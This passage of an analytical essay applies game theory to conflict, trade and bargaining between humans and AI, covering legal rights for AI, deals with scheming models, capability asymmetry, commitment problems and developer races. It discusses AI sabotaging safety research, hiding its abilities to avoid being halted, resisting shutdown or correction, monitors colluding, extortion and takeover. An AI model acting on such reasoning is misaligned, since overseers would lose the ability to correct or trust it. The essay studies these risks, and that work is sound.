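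If both sides expect enough trades, the game looks like this, where *V* is the total value of peaceful trade to each side:

| | AI trades | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trade** | *V* / *V* | 0 / 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000 / 0 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

When *V* is above 5,000, attacking is no longer the dominant strategy. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they have turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A player should trade only if the chance that the other side will trade is at least 1,000/(*V* − 4,000), so peace requires less trust as *V* rises.

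| Expected number of trades | Value of peace to each side | Confidence needed to choose peace |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

Trade offers little security if it is worth only slightly more than conquest. The law can help even without changing the payoffs, because each side then knows what to expect from the other. Salib and Goldstein would grant AI legal rights early, while it is still too weak to be dangerous. Humans could dominate such systems, so giving up some of the gains they could take would be a believable sign that they intend to trade.

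The calculation does not account for the possibility that trade will stop. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of trades required, but with enough discounting, no number is enough. If each trade leads to another with probability δ, the expected number of trades is 1/(1 − δ), so δ must be above 0.9994 for trade to be worth more than 5,000. At δ = 0.999, the expected 1,000 trades are worth 3,000 in total, which is less than attacking is worth. The numbers are only illustrative, and larger gains from each trade would lower the threshold. If each trade were worth 30, 167 trades would be enough.

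The model also assumes that an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 however much it has already earned from trade. Salib and Goldstein show the effect in an appendix with smaller numbers and three rounds. Attacking alone gives a total of 10, mutual attack gives each side 2, and each round of honoured contracts adds 4. Three good rounds are worth 12, so both sides can keep the peace. But if both break their contracts in the first round, they earn only 1 from it and can reach at most 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. That is less than the 10 from attacking alone, so both attack and end up with 2.

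If an attacker instead kept its past earnings, each side would attack in the last of the three rounds, because attacking would add 10 and trading only 4. By backward induction, peace would then fail from the start. In an open-ended game, peace would require both sides to always expect future trade to be worth more than an attack. Past trade might build trust, but it wouldn't make attacking less profitable.

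Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. Neither case involved a party that could copy itself or learn to do everyone else's work. Trade can also keep the peace only while humans can offer resources or labour that are useful to AI systems.

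### Are these the right payoffs?

The payoffs in the matrix are assumed from what an attack might achieve, since nobody has measured them. Salib and Goldstein grant that the state of nature could instead be a stag hunt or a game of chicken. It would be chicken if mutual war were worse for each side than giving in. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because theorists often use it to model conflict and because it is the hardest of the three to escape.

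The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2025 for modelling relations between humans and AI as a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is worth more to each side than domination. As Mossakowski and Grass describe his argument, even if both sides mean well, war could still break out because each can destroy the other. He concludes that humans should surrender first, provided the chance that the AI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold. An AI with nothing to fear from humans would have no defensive reason to attack them.

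Mossakowski and Grass reply that the choice is artificially narrow. Humans could show they are willing to cooperate without giving up their defences, and would have more than one turn to do so. Surrender is also hard to reverse if the AI turns out to be hostile.

A draft essay, *From Conflict to Coexistence*, varies the payoffs to see when peace becomes an equilibrium. In one version, AI manages supply chains and power grids, but people still run the physical equipment. In another, the two sides depend on each other much more. The essay also replaces humanity with a single AI company, first while the AI needs the company's computers and staff, and then once it no longer needs them. The table shows the AI's payoffs when humans, or the company, leave it alone.

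| | AI attacks | AI stays peaceful | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original state of nature | 5,000 | 3,000 | Mutual attack |
| Moderate economic ties | 4,000 | 3,500 | Mutual attack |
| Deep economic ties | 3,000 | 4,000 | Peace or mutual attack |
| AI depends on its company | 1,500 | 4,000 | Peace or mutual attack |
| AI can do without its company | 5,000 | 4,000 | Mutual attack |

With moderate economic ties, humans no longer gain by attacking a peaceful AI, since their payoff would be 3,000 if they attacked and 3,500 if they kept the peace. But the AI still does better by attacking, so humans have to attack in self-defence. Peace requires that each side would be worse off if it started a war, so it can end if one side becomes less dependent on the other.

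Peace also requires less trust when ties are deep. In that version, mutual attack is worth only 500 to each side, and humans would get 2,000 by attacking a peaceful AI. Staying peaceful is the better choice for humans if they think there is at least a 20% chance that the AI will do the same, and for the AI if it thinks there is at least a 33% chance that humans will.

The essay presents a similar game between a state and an AI built into its security services. That game has a third equilibrium in which both sides choose at random and attack about 77% of the time. At that probability, each side is indifferent between attack and peace, so a side should choose peace whenever it thinks the chance that the other side will attack is lower than about 77%. The figure therefore means nearly the opposite of the strong bias towards conflict that the essay infers from it.

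These low thresholds depend on how bad the models assume the worst outcome is. A side's payoff is only 200 to 1,000 lower if the other side destroys it than if the two fight a ruinous war. People who think extinction is far worse than that would need much more confidence before leaving an AI alone.

### Deals that need no new law

Humans could also pay an AI for its help without giving it legal rights. Redwood Research studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. Its *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes such deals with AI systems that secretly work towards their own goals but are too weak to take over. The AI would stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws, and demonstrate what it had been hiding. In return, its developer would donate money to a foundation that would spend it on the AI's behalf.

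A weak AI has few good alternatives to trading with humans. Redwood Research focuses on systems that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future and that their developers will soon replace. Such an AI could help a more powerful successor take over, but the successor might not share its goals. The two also can't agree on terms in advance because the successor doesn't exist yet, whereas humans can make an offer now.

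Suppose taking over would be worth 100 to an AI and failing would be worth 0. With a 1% chance of success, the attempt is worth 1 on average. If humans offer a payment worth 5, the AI should accept as long as it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that they will pay. An AI with a 50% chance of taking over would turn down anything worth less than 50, even if it trusted humans completely. Humans therefore have to offer more as AI becomes more capable, unless the AI's goals are easy to satisfy and it gains little from more resources.

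Someone also has to check that the AI has kept its side of the deal. Engineers can test a reported security flaw at once, but they may not be able to tell whether an AI has stopped sabotaging research. Redwood Research suggests holding most of the money in trust until better tools can show what the AI was doing. Delaying payment also gives the AI a reason to keep humans in control, because otherwise nobody will pay it.

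It is also unclear who such a deal would bind. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model, and a copy that agrees to something in one conversation won't normally remember it in the next. Redwood Research proposes training the model on documents about the deal, so that every copy knows the terms.

### Can an AI believe a human promise?

Redwood Research thinks the main obstacle to trade is making human promises credible. An AI can't sue a developer that refuses to pay. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because the developer can remember any secret it reveals, while the AI may forget the conversation. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that AI systems are easy to deceive because humans control so much of their situation.

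Researchers also routinely deceive AI systems. They put models in invented situations to see whether the models will misbehave, and an offer of payment for a confession could be another such test. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says developers have a particular incentive to trick their models into revealing misalignment. If 19 out of 20 such offers were fake, an offer of 5 would be worth only 0.25 on average to the AI in the example above, less than the 1 it expects from trying to take over. Raising the offer above 20 would in theory make up for the doubt, but Redwood Research warns that overly generous offers are harder to believe.

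Transformer describes a proposal by Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton to mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag that developers would never use in a test. Developers would also compensate models they had deceived for safety testing. The tag would be useful only if developers kept it out of tests even when using it to lie would reveal something important. Developers who promised never to lie to their models would have to give up many current tests.

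Redwood Research's proposed foundation would only partly solve the problem, because the AI would have to trust the foundation's trustees instead of the developer. The trustees could also sign contracts, which the AI can't do itself. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests avoiding long-term promises where possible and prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon. Quick deals don't help with the most valuable promise an AI could make, which is never to attempt a takeover.

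Researchers have made at least one such offer and kept their word. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at Claude's developer, Anthropic, gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. According to Transformer, Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed Claude's behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish. The experiment shows that developers can keep promises to a model, but not that payment can buy cooperation the model would otherwise refuse.

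Payment could also backfire. If a developer pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, a model might learn to scheme and keep the evidence to sell later. Salib told Transformer that confessing could leave the AI worse off too, because the developer might respond by retraining it or never releasing it. The AI would then miss the later trade that was supposed to make peace worthwhile. Pan thinks legal rights would make deals easier to enforce but aren't strictly necessary.

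### Would rights make AI too powerful?

An AI that can own property can become rich, and it could spend its money on weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this risk but argue that a stronger AI doesn't automatically prefer war. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both gain from any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from war and humans 8%. A peaceful split can still benefit both, but humans may get little more than 8%.

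They also argue that rights make little difference to AI that humans can easily control or to AI that humans can't resist at all. For AI between these extremes, they expect war to be almost certain without rights, so granting rights can only make it less likely. The danger is that delaying war will give the AI time to become unbeatable.

The case for granting AI systems rights is much weaker for anyone who doubts that war is the default. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that humans would win an immediate war half the time, and that if they grant rights, either peace lasts or the AI grows strong enough to win for certain. If war is certain without rights, granting them improves humans' chance of survival as long as peace has more than a 50% chance of lasting. But if there were a 70% chance of avoiding war even without rights, humans would already survive 85% of the time, so peace under the new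 rights would have to be more than 85% likely to last.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI to improve its own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and it could require the AI to disclose how it uses computing power. Courts could fine an AI that breaks these rules, because an AI with property has something to lose. The fines would have to reflect how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might do no immediate harm. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI the rights to privacy and self-improvement. They would deny it the right to reproduce as well, because an AI could copy itself so quickly that its copies soon outnumbered people.

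Humans could also ensure that AI would have much to lose from a war. An off switch that works only some of the time would still deter AI, as would a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing those chips might hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people.

Some critics fear that society would find it hard to revoke the rights. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would quickly agree to do so if AI systems did something terrible. This reply raises a problem for their own argument, because rights that humans can easily revoke are a weak promise. The promise works best if humans would revoke the rights only after an attack, as under grim trigger. The AI would have to believe that humans wouldn't also revoke them whenever that became profitable.

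### Would protecting AI make it harder to control?

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, objects to protecting the welfare of AI models at all. He argues that if models learn in training that their welfare matters, they will be very hard to control.

The off-switch game shows how this could happen. Suppose the AI shares its user's payoff but also gets *v* from staying switched on. Acting at once is now worth 2 + *v*. Deferring to a reliable user is worth 6 + 0.6*v*, because the user will switch it off 40% of the time. If *v* is above 10, the AI does better by acting without permission, even though it still shares the user's payoff.

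Salib and Goldstein can accept part of this objection. Their case for rights rests on human safety and doesn't require AI to be conscious or able to suffer. They also think protecting AI systems from deletion wouldn't be enough to keep people safe. But their proposal would still treat AI systems as parties with interests of their own, and training a model to see itself that way might create the conflict that trade is supposed to manage.

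Their strongest reply is that the conflict may arise anyway, and they cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. Mossakowski and Grass go further and argue that strict control could itself provoke a rebellion, so developers should gradually give AI more independence as it proves cooperative. They say this proposal still needs testing. A mistake could be hard to undo if the AI was only pretending to cooperate.

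The disagreement is partly about how training affects a model, and experiments could help settle that part. Researchers could train otherwise identical models, some with statements that their welfare matters and some without, and compare how often they resist shutdown. Developers can offer a model payment without teaching it to value its own survival. In the Claude experiment, for example, the donation went to causes the model chose, which could benefit even if the model was shut down.

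## Would humans still gain if AI no longer needed them?

Trade can keep the peace between humans and AI only while humans have something to sell that AI systems would buy. A party that is worse at every job can still gain from trade because of comparative advantage, so humans could still have something to sell even if AI did every job better. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if the work they give up to do it is worth less than the work someone else would have to give up.

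In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) gives the example of a one-hour medical appointment. A human doctor produces $200 of value in that hour. An AI doctor would produce $1,000, but the same computing power could produce $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. If the AI sees the patient, they produce $1,000 plus whatever little the human can earn elsewhere. The human therefore keeps the job, even though the AI would produce more value in it.

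### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

Salib and Goldstein apply the argument to an AI that has its own goals. They imagine one that only wants to discover prime numbers and is better than people at every job, including maintaining its own servers. Suppose it can use an hour of chip time either to find 1,000 primes or to make ten repairs with a robot. It then gives up 100 primes for each repair it makes. If a person can make one repair an hour, the AI gains by hiring that person as long as the hourly wage takes less chip time to provide than finding 100 primes. For example, if it provides medical research in return, and that research takes as much chip time as finding 20 primes, it gains 80 primes per repair.

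If the AI becomes ten times better at finding primes, it could find 1,000 primes in the time it takes to do one repair itself, so it can pay people ten times as much to do the repair. Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade with people can become more valuable as AI becomes more capable.

This works because chips are scarce and people don't need chips to live. It fails if people do need the scarce resource, such as energy. Suppose the food, heat and shelter that keep a person working for an hour take energy that the AI could use to find 150 primes. The repair is still worth only 100 primes, so the AI does better by making the repair itself and using the person's energy too. Greater AI capability doesn't help, because both numbers grow by the same factor. People would still have a comparative advantage in repairs, but they couldn't live on the wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise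 notes that the principle doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above subsistence.

Smith accepts this exception. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived because people had better uses for the land and labour that horses required. He doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. He expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. But he assumes throughout that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and he worries that this could end.

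### How much would an uncaring AI leave for people?

Comparative advantage shows that people can add something to what AI produces, but not that they add enough to pay for what they need. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) compares the value people add with the cost of their needs in a model of bargaining between humans and AI, each treated as a single party.

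Humans get a share *x* of one unit of resources, and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are for humans. Before AI, humans have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive for them, a share of 0.2 gives them the same payoff, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. Any larger share makes them better off than before AI.

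The AI's capability, κ, is how much it can produce towards its own goals from one unit of resources. It reaches this level only if humans get enough to keep their labour and infrastructure going. Otherwise, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of κ, where θ measures its independence. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.

An AI that cares nothing for people will leave them a share *x* only if it keeps more with their help than it could produce without it. So κ(1 − *x*) must be greater than κθ, which means *x* must be less than 1 − θ. The table shows the result for a capability of 10.

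| Independence θ | AI's output without humans | Upper limit on the human share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

Humans gain only if their share is more than 0.2, so an uncaring AI can leave them better off only while θ is below 0.8. This assumes that a share of 0.2 is enough to keep human labour and infrastructure going. Capability doesn't affect this threshold because it raises the AI's output equally with and without people. A very capable AI that needs people can therefore be a better partner than a weaker one that doesn't.

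The repair example shows how θ could rise even while people keep their comparative advantage. An hour of human repairs saves the AI a tenth of an hour of chip time. If there are as many chips as workers, the workers account for about 9% of the AI's total output. If there are 100 times as many chips as workers, they account for about 0.1%. Each hour of repairs still saves the AI the same amount of chip time, but losing all the workers would barely reduce its output.

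### A deal can be better than no deal and worse than the past

The calculation so far shows whether a deal that benefits humans is possible, but not whether they will get it. As in the division of the tokens, the outcome depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. If it does fail, humans may be much worse off than they were before AI.

Suppose that a breakdown in talks would leave humans with half their pre-AI payoff, whether through war or because AI outbid them for land and energy. Their disagreement point would then be about 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could offer them a share of just under 0.08, which gives them that payoff, and they would have no reason to refuse. This could happen even if the AI depended completely on people, as long as that share was enough to keep them working. The deal would be peaceful and waste nothing,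 but people would be only half as well off as before AI.

Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. In 62% of them, a deal could benefit both sides even if the AI did not care about humans at all, but the bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

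### The power to do damage

Humans could also gain leverage by threatening to harm the AI if talks fail. In the model, γ is the output humans could destroy, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. The AI then gets κ(θ − γ) if talks fail, so it will accept any human share below about 1 − θ + γ. At θ = 0.9, a γ of 0.15 raises this limit from 0.1 to 0.25, which is enough for humans to gain.

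When the AI is fully independent, γ alone must be greater than 0.2. This condition becomes harder to meet as the AI becomes more capable. If humans can destroy 3 units of output, γ is 0.3 when the AI's capability is 10 but only 0.03 when it is 100. For humans to keep the same leverage, the damage they can do would have to grow in proportion to the AI's capability.

Salib and Goldstein think this leverage could last a long time. To ignore it, an AI would have to be almost certain of winning a war, and win it too fast for people to destroy chips and power stations as they lost. But an arrangement that depends only on this threat isn't mutually beneficial. The AI would be better off if people didn't exist and would have a reason to look for ways to disarm them.

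### How much would the AI have to care?

An AI that needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them will leave them resources only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents alignment as a number α between 0 and 1, where the AI gives weight α to the human payoff and 1 − α to its own output.

A fully independent AI that leaves humans a share of 0.2 gives up 0.2κ of output, and humans get a payoff of 0.63. The AI does better this way than by keeping everything only if α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 0.2κ. The middle column below gives the lowest α that satisfies this condition, and α must be at least this high however the two sides bargain. The last column gives the α that humans need in the limit where the AI has all the bargaining power.

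| Capability κ | Lower bound on α | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

These figures depend on the units in which the model measures each side's payoff, so an α of 0.76 doesn't mean that an AI is "76% aligned". The important result is that the required α approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable, because leaving the same share to people means giving up more and more of its own goal. This assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that as its capability grows, extra resources become ever more valuable to it than to people.

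### Why a growing power can't promise today's terms

Humans who expect to lose their leverage could try to settle the terms while they still have it. But an AI that is becoming stronger may be unable to make a believable promise to keep to them. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyses this problem for states, building on earlier work by Fearon. Some peaceful division is always better for both sides than a destructive war, but they may fight anyway if they can't trust each other to keep to it.

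Suppose humans and AI have 100 units of resources to divide this decade and 100 in the next. A war now would destroy 20% of each decade's resources, and the winner would take the rest. Humans have a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next decade.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 160 = 144 and the AI can expect 16. If they keep the peace, they get at most 100 this decade. Next decade the AI will accept no less than 72, because that is what it could then expect from a war over the remaining 80. Humans would then get at most 28, for a total of 128. Since this is less than 144, humans attack now.

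Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 100 this decade and 50 in the next. Humans would get 150 instead of 144, and the AI 50 instead of 16. But once the AI was stronger, it could expect 72 from fighting and would get only 50 from keeping its promise. Humans can foresee this, so they don't accept the promise.

The result depends heavily on the size and speed of the shift. If the humans' chance of winning fell only from 90% to 60%, they could count on at least 48 next decade. They could then get 148 from peace, more than they expect from war.

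Humans might also respond by halting AI development, even when continuing could benefit both sides. Mohseni gives an example in which humans and AI reach one agreement now and would have to bargain again after the AI becomes far more capable. Across a range of possible values for the AI's later independence and bargaining power, humans wastefully halt in 65% of cases if α is 0 and in 86% if α is 0.8. The rate is higher at 0.8 because a moderately caring AI gives humans a better deal now, so they have more to lose by going on. These wasteful halts disappear only when α reaches about 0.998.

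A binding commitment by the AI would let humans keep gaining after it no longer needed them, but the commitment would have to hold even if the AI could later outthink whoever enforced it. The terms would also reflect each side's power when they were agreed, so humans would do better to negotiate early, while the AI still needs them.

### Are humans and AI especially likely to fight?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that AI would make such shifts unusually large and fast. AI improves as developers add data and computing power, it sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and it may speed up its own development. States have attacked over smaller changes. Israel, for example, bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

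Some of the things humans and AI would most want to bargain over would shift power between them. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and one that gains the right to improve itself becomes stronger. Even a compromise on either point would change who could enforce later agreements.

The two sides might also disagree about who would win. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side believes it has a 70% chance of victory. Each expects to get 0.7 × 80% = 56% of the resources by fighting. These shares add up to 112%, so no peaceful split can give both sides that much.

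Goldstein gives several reasons to expect this kind of disagreement. A score on an AI test can't be converted into a probability of winning a war, and there has been no war between humans and AI to learn from. Human leaders may assume that AI will always obey. Both sides also have a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when strength is hard to measure.

More careful testing would help only if AI systems showed what they could do. In another part of his model, Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its abilities even if it is well aligned. If continuing is worth 10 to the AI and tests catch 40% of attempts to hide, hiding has an expected value of 6, so the AI will hide whenever the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 6 on the same scale. Finding that an AI had hidden its abilities would then not help humans judge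 whether its goals were dangerous.

Goldstein identifies conditions that make war more likely, but his argument doesn't give a probability of war. Most of his evidence comes from wars between states, and some of it is more hopeful: a rising power that profits from trade may be content with existing terms, and gradual shifts in power leave more time to renegotiate.

He also limits the argument to AI with roughly human-level power. He compares a much greater imbalance to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side risks so little that models of strategic conflict no longer apply. War might then become less likely because humans would have no hope of winning. But, as in the deal above, they could have peace and still be worse off than before AI.

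### Losing leverage without a fight

People could also lose their influence gradually, without a war, which the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. In Mohseni's summary, they argue that governments, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, institutions will have less reason to respond to people. Mohseni compares this to states that need little tax revenue from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

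Some people would lose their leverage much sooner than others. If many groups can supply the work an AI needs, they will undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had with no deal. This could happen even if the AI couldn't function without the work. A group that alone controls something essential, such as chip production, can hold out for more.

Mohseni illustrates this with an elite of 5% of the population that controls what the AI depends on. Even with no alignment, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence (θ) passes 0.92. When θ is 0.5, the other 95% need an alignment level (α) of 0.81 to be better off. However, this gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail. If it had the same bargaining power as the elite and no more to lose, it would need no alignment when θ is 0.5.

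Control over chips may therefore protect only the people who have it. Everyone else would depend on how those people chose to treat them.

### Would growth make people cheap to keep?

One reply to Mohseni is that AI could make the economy so productive that people would need only a tiny share of it. Suppose the AI's capability rises from 10 to 100 and resources become 50 times as productive for people, instead of five times. People then need a share of only 0.02. By leaving them this share, the AI gives up 0.02 × 100 = 2 units of output, the same as before, so the lower bound on α stays at 0.76 instead of rising to 0.97.

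This is a serious objection to the claim that alignment must become nearly perfect. But it doesn't apply if the AI doesn't care about people at all, because a fully independent AI would then lose something by leaving them even 0.02 and gain nothing in return. Mohseni also doubts that human needs can keep shrinking, since people will always require some land, food and energy.

### Might AI simply leave people alone?

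In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion that followed it, Barnett (2024) argues that as people lost influence, harming them would become easier but also less useful. Modern people rarely have reason to attack hunter-gatherers, who don't stand in their way. One objection is that people destroy wild animals' habitats without meaning them harm. Barnett answers that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate agreements and could upgrade their own abilities. AI systems might also adopt a norm of protecting weaker agents, since each could one day be the weaker one.

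Steven Byrnes replied in the same discussion that bargaining could become extortion. An AI might demand payment for not releasing a pandemic, and people would be better off paying than refusing. As people became weaker, the terms would get worse. Barnett answered that AI would create so much wealth that people would still be better off than if AI had never existed, though he acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this claim.

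In Mohseni's terms, Barnett and Byrnes differ over the human disagreement point, which is what people are left with if they and AI reach no deal. If AI takes nothing from them, they keep what they had before AI, so the relationship is no longer mutually beneficial but they are no worse off. If AI wants their land and energy, it can harm them without any hostility by outbidding them. Barnett's argument therefore depends both on humans being irrelevant to AI and on AI having little use for the things people live on.

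Mohseni agrees that an AI whose goals can be satisfied has little reason to harm people who want only material comfort. But people may also want to be able to correct the AI, which threatens even a modest goal. Suppose people care equally about comfort and control, and full human control would give them a 50% chance of correcting the AI. If the AI has all the bargaining power and has fully achieved its goal, it will accept their control only if its α is at least 0.5. With a 90% chance of correction, the minimum is about 0.64. As in the off-switch game, the AI has more reason to resist oversight that is more effective, though the minimum α doesn't rise with capability.

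### Would competition among AI systems help?

If several AI systems compete to work with people, they will raise the human share. The share still can't exceed 1 − θ, because no AI will give up more than human help is worth to it. At θ = 0.9, competition can raise the share to 0.1 at most, half of what people need in the example. But copies of the same model might bargain together instead of competing.

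Competition can even work against people if AI systems that keep more resources spread faster. Suppose aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half the misaligned systems and take 30% of what those systems have, misaligned systems keep 85% on average, while aligned ones keep 80%, so the misaligned systems take over. If monitors took 50% instead, misaligned systems would keep only 75% on average and would die out.

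That remedy is weaker if AI systems do the monitoring, because misaligned monitors might not report each other. With the 25% penalty, aligned systems would win only while misaligned ones made up less than 20% of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Developers can also penalize misaligned systems by retiring them, and customers can do so by no longer using them. If they do this reliably, the systems that spread will be the ones people prefer, as with domesticated animals.

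### Can the law protect people who have no leverage?

Laws might guarantee people a share of what AI produces, or protect property they could live on. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the legal rights they propose for AI would do little if people had nothing left to trade.

A law can also work by penalizing AI for harming people. In the model, this is another source of γ. If courts could reliably destroy or confiscate a quarter of a fully independent AI's potential output, the AI would have a reason to leave people slightly more than the 0.2 they need. It is unclear who could do this to an AI far more capable than any human institution. If another AI enforced the law, people would depend on that AI's alignment, and a limit built into the AI itself would be a form of alignment.

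Mohseni applies similar reasoning to AI that remains a tool with no goals of its own. People are then bargaining with whoever controls the AI, and α is how much that person or group cares about everyone else. In that case, ordinary politics could still protect people, but only if they kept some power over those in control.

### Which assumptions carry the result?

The conclusion that trade alone will stop benefiting people depends mainly on θ approaching 1, which Mohseni assumes rather than derives from the model. For that to happen, AI would have to do all the work people do, and robots would have to run the whole supply chain for chips and power. If new tasks for people kept appearing, AI might always need people. Mohseni also assumes that any damage people can do will shrink relative to what AI can produce.

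The model also has only one kind of resource, which both sides want, so it leaves out Smith's hopeful case, in which AI is short of chips and people need food. An AI could then leave people their farms and lose little. It would have reason to take them only if it could turn land and energy into more chips, so the outcome depends on how easily one resource can replace another.

The stronger claim, that alignment must be nearly perfect, also requires assuming that the AI's goals are insatiable. In Mohseni's test of 16,384 combinations, 42% required an α between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability. When that value didn't grow, none required an α of 0.9 or more. People gained without any alignment in 37% of combinations either way. Making an AI's goals easier to satisfy would therefore reduce how much it had to care about people for both sides to gain, but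 an AI that didn't need people would still have to care to some degree.

Some of these assumptions can be checked as AI develops. Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and power, because a system's capability alone doesn't show how much leverage people have over it.

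## Is the race between AI developers a prisoner's dilemma?

How long people have to settle terms with more capable AI depends partly on how fast companies and states build it. Many commentators think these developers can't slow down, because each would gain by racing ahead whatever the others did. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that any arms-control deal on advanced AI would be very unstable, since a country that fell months behind might never catch up, but the essay disputes this view. Much of the disagreement is about how bad a disaster would be for the developers themselves.

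### A prize and a shared risk

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10, and each can work cautiously or fast. They split the prize equally unless only one works fast, in which case that developer wins all of it. If one or both work fast, there is a 20% risk of a disaster, in which nobody gets the prize and each developer loses *L*.

If both developers are cautious, each gets 5. If only one is fast, it averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2*L*, or 8 − 0.2*L*, and the cautious one averages −0.2*L*. If both are fast, each averages 4 − 0.2*L*. The table shows your payoffs for two values of *L*.

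| | *L* = 10 | *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 5 | 5 |
| You cautious, rival fast | −2 | −4 |
| You fast, rival cautious | 6 | 4 |
| Both fast | 2 | 0 |

If your rival is cautious, working fast is better only if 8 − 0.2*L* is more than 5, which means that *L* must be below 15. If your rival is fast, working fast gains you 4 whatever *L* is, because the 20% risk exists either way. Working fast is therefore the dominant strategy when *L* is below 15, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. When *L* is above 15, the race is a stag hunt, and caution is the better choice if you think your rival's chance of being cautious is more than 4/(1 + 0.2*L*). This threshold is 80% when *L* is 20 and 50% when *L* is 35.

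Both developers have to fear disaster enough. If *L* is 30 for you but only 10 for your rival, the rival will work fast whatever you do, and your best reply is to work fast too.

The threshold of 15 is one and a half times the prize. At a 10% risk of disaster, the threshold would be four times the prize, and at 5% nine times. It also depends on how much developers give up by being cautious. If cautious developers never built the AI at all, mutual caution would be worth 0 instead of 5, and *L* would have to be above 40 to sustain it. A permanent ban is therefore harder to sustain than a slowdown that leaves a prize to share.

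The example assumes that a second fast developer adds no risk. Suppose instead that each fast developer adds an independent 20% risk, for a total of 36% when both are fast. If *L* is above 20, you would then do better to stay cautious even against a fast rival, and the race would be neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

### How bad would disaster be, and for whom?

In the essay's model, the race turns from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt when the risk of disaster passes *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the cost of disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The commentator Hunter Ash had argued that mutual restraint makes sense only if the risk is well above 50%. In this model, a threshold that high would require disaster to be no worse than winning is good.

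Ash's main worry was that a rival could build the AI in secret and win before anyone could respond. The worse it is to lose this way, the more confident a developer must be that its rival will be cautious before choosing caution itself. In the worked example, if losing to a rival reduced a developer's payoff by another 10, the confidence needed at *L* = 20 would rise from 80% to 92%. The point at which the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt would stay the same, because a developer deciding whether to break mutual caution compares only the payoffs it would get against a cautious rival. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to insist on verification, even if the race is a stag hunt.

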